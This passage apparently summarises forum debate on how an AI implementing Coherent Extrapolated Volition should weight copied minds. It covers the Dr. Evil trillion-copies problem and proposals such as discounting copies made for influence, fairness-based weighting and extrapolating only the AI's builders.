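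An anonymous commenter suggested finding the most extreme existing humans and including every possible mind between them. A trillion near-identical copies would then count for little, but unusual minds would have a lot of influence. If ordinary people range from 0 to 10, the middle is 5. Dr. Evil could move the middle to 15 by creating a single mind at 30.

MugaSofer raised a more basic problem. For every possible human mind, there is another with exactly the opposite preferences. If both counted equally, their preferences would cancel and the AI would have no reason to do anything. To avoid this, the AI could give more weight to minds that are more likely to exist, but it would then need to decide how likely each one is. If it based those probabilities on the minds around it, copying a mind would again give its preferences more weight.

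### Discounting copies made to gain influence

Gunnar_Zarncke's proposal is to ignore changes in population that someone made to gain weight in CEV. This requires knowing people's motives, which are usually hard to prove, but an AI that could extrapolate people's wishes might also be able to read their intentions. If Dr. Evil made his copies after forming the plan, every one of them would remember it. He could still pay a company to copy him without telling it why. If he also had an innocent reason to copy himself, the AI would have to estimate how many copies he would have made for that reason alone.

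Gunnar_Zarncke also replied to Jiro's objection about past mass murders that societies in effect stop holding people responsible for very old crimes. He compared CEV to a will. In his view, an heir who murders another heir after the benefactor's death normally loses her share, but one who did so before the death keeps it unless the will says otherwise. He thought the will's wording would determine whether an heir's children or clones get their own shares. By this comparison, whoever writes the AI's instructions would decide how much weight copies get.

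The AI would need those instructions before it counted the copies. Scott Alexander at first suggested that a well-designed AI would commit to destroying the copies of anyone who made a trillion of them, because the threat would deter people and so increase utility. Dai asked whose utility he meant. If Dr. Evil's copies already had 99 percent of the weight, the AI would be trying to satisfy them and have no reason to punish them. Alexander agreed that the AI could deter later attempts but would not act against copies it had already counted.

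JGWeissman proposed that the AI first extrapolate only what a small group of moral philosophers would consider fair, then use the resulting rules to weight all of humanity. Kodos96 objected that someone would have to choose the philosophers, and that anyone who knew how to choose the right people could let them set the AI's goals directly. Torekp thought the AI could ask everyone what was fair, since Dr. Evil's copies would admit that they didn't care about fairness. Vladimir_Nesov replied that a truly evil person might sincerely believe it was fair for Dr. Evil to rule the universe.

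### Extrapolating only the builders

AlexMennen suggested that the AI's builder should extrapolate only her own wishes. If she cares about other people, she will want the AI to respect what they want, and she can judge what Dr. Evil's copies deserve. A forum user similarly asks in *Two questions about CEV that worry me* why Yudkowsky could not tell the AI to examine him alone and infer his best idea for fulfilling humanity's wishes.

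Roko doubted that the result would be close to what humanity as a whole would choose, because we have little idea how much people's extrapolated wishes would differ. But he said he would use his own wishes too, so he was not defending equal weighting. Dai's view was similar. He thought Yudkowsky had two reasons for including everyone, fairness and a better chance of a good outcome. He found neither particularly convincing, though he wondered whether he was missing something.

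Yudkowsky's further reason is to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting point. He asks what advice we would give to terrorists who were building such an AI, and proposes to follow that advice himself. He deletes the adviser's own name before reading the advice, so nobody could advise putting one particular person in charge. "Extrapolate only me" becomes "extrapolate only whoever builds the AI", which most people would reject if they did not expect to be the builder.

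The same test counts against giving every copy full weight. A rule that counts all of one person's copies would have to count everyone else's too, so people would race to copy themselves. Extrapolating only the builders' volition would replace that race with one to build the AI first, or to seize it from the people who did.

It would also leave the problem of copies unsolved unless the AI had only one builder. When Houshalter made a similar proposal, JoshuaZ pointed out that many people would probably work on the AI, and Houshalter replied that they could decide democratically among themselves. In a team of 20 with one vote per copy, one member could get a majority by making 19 copies of herself.
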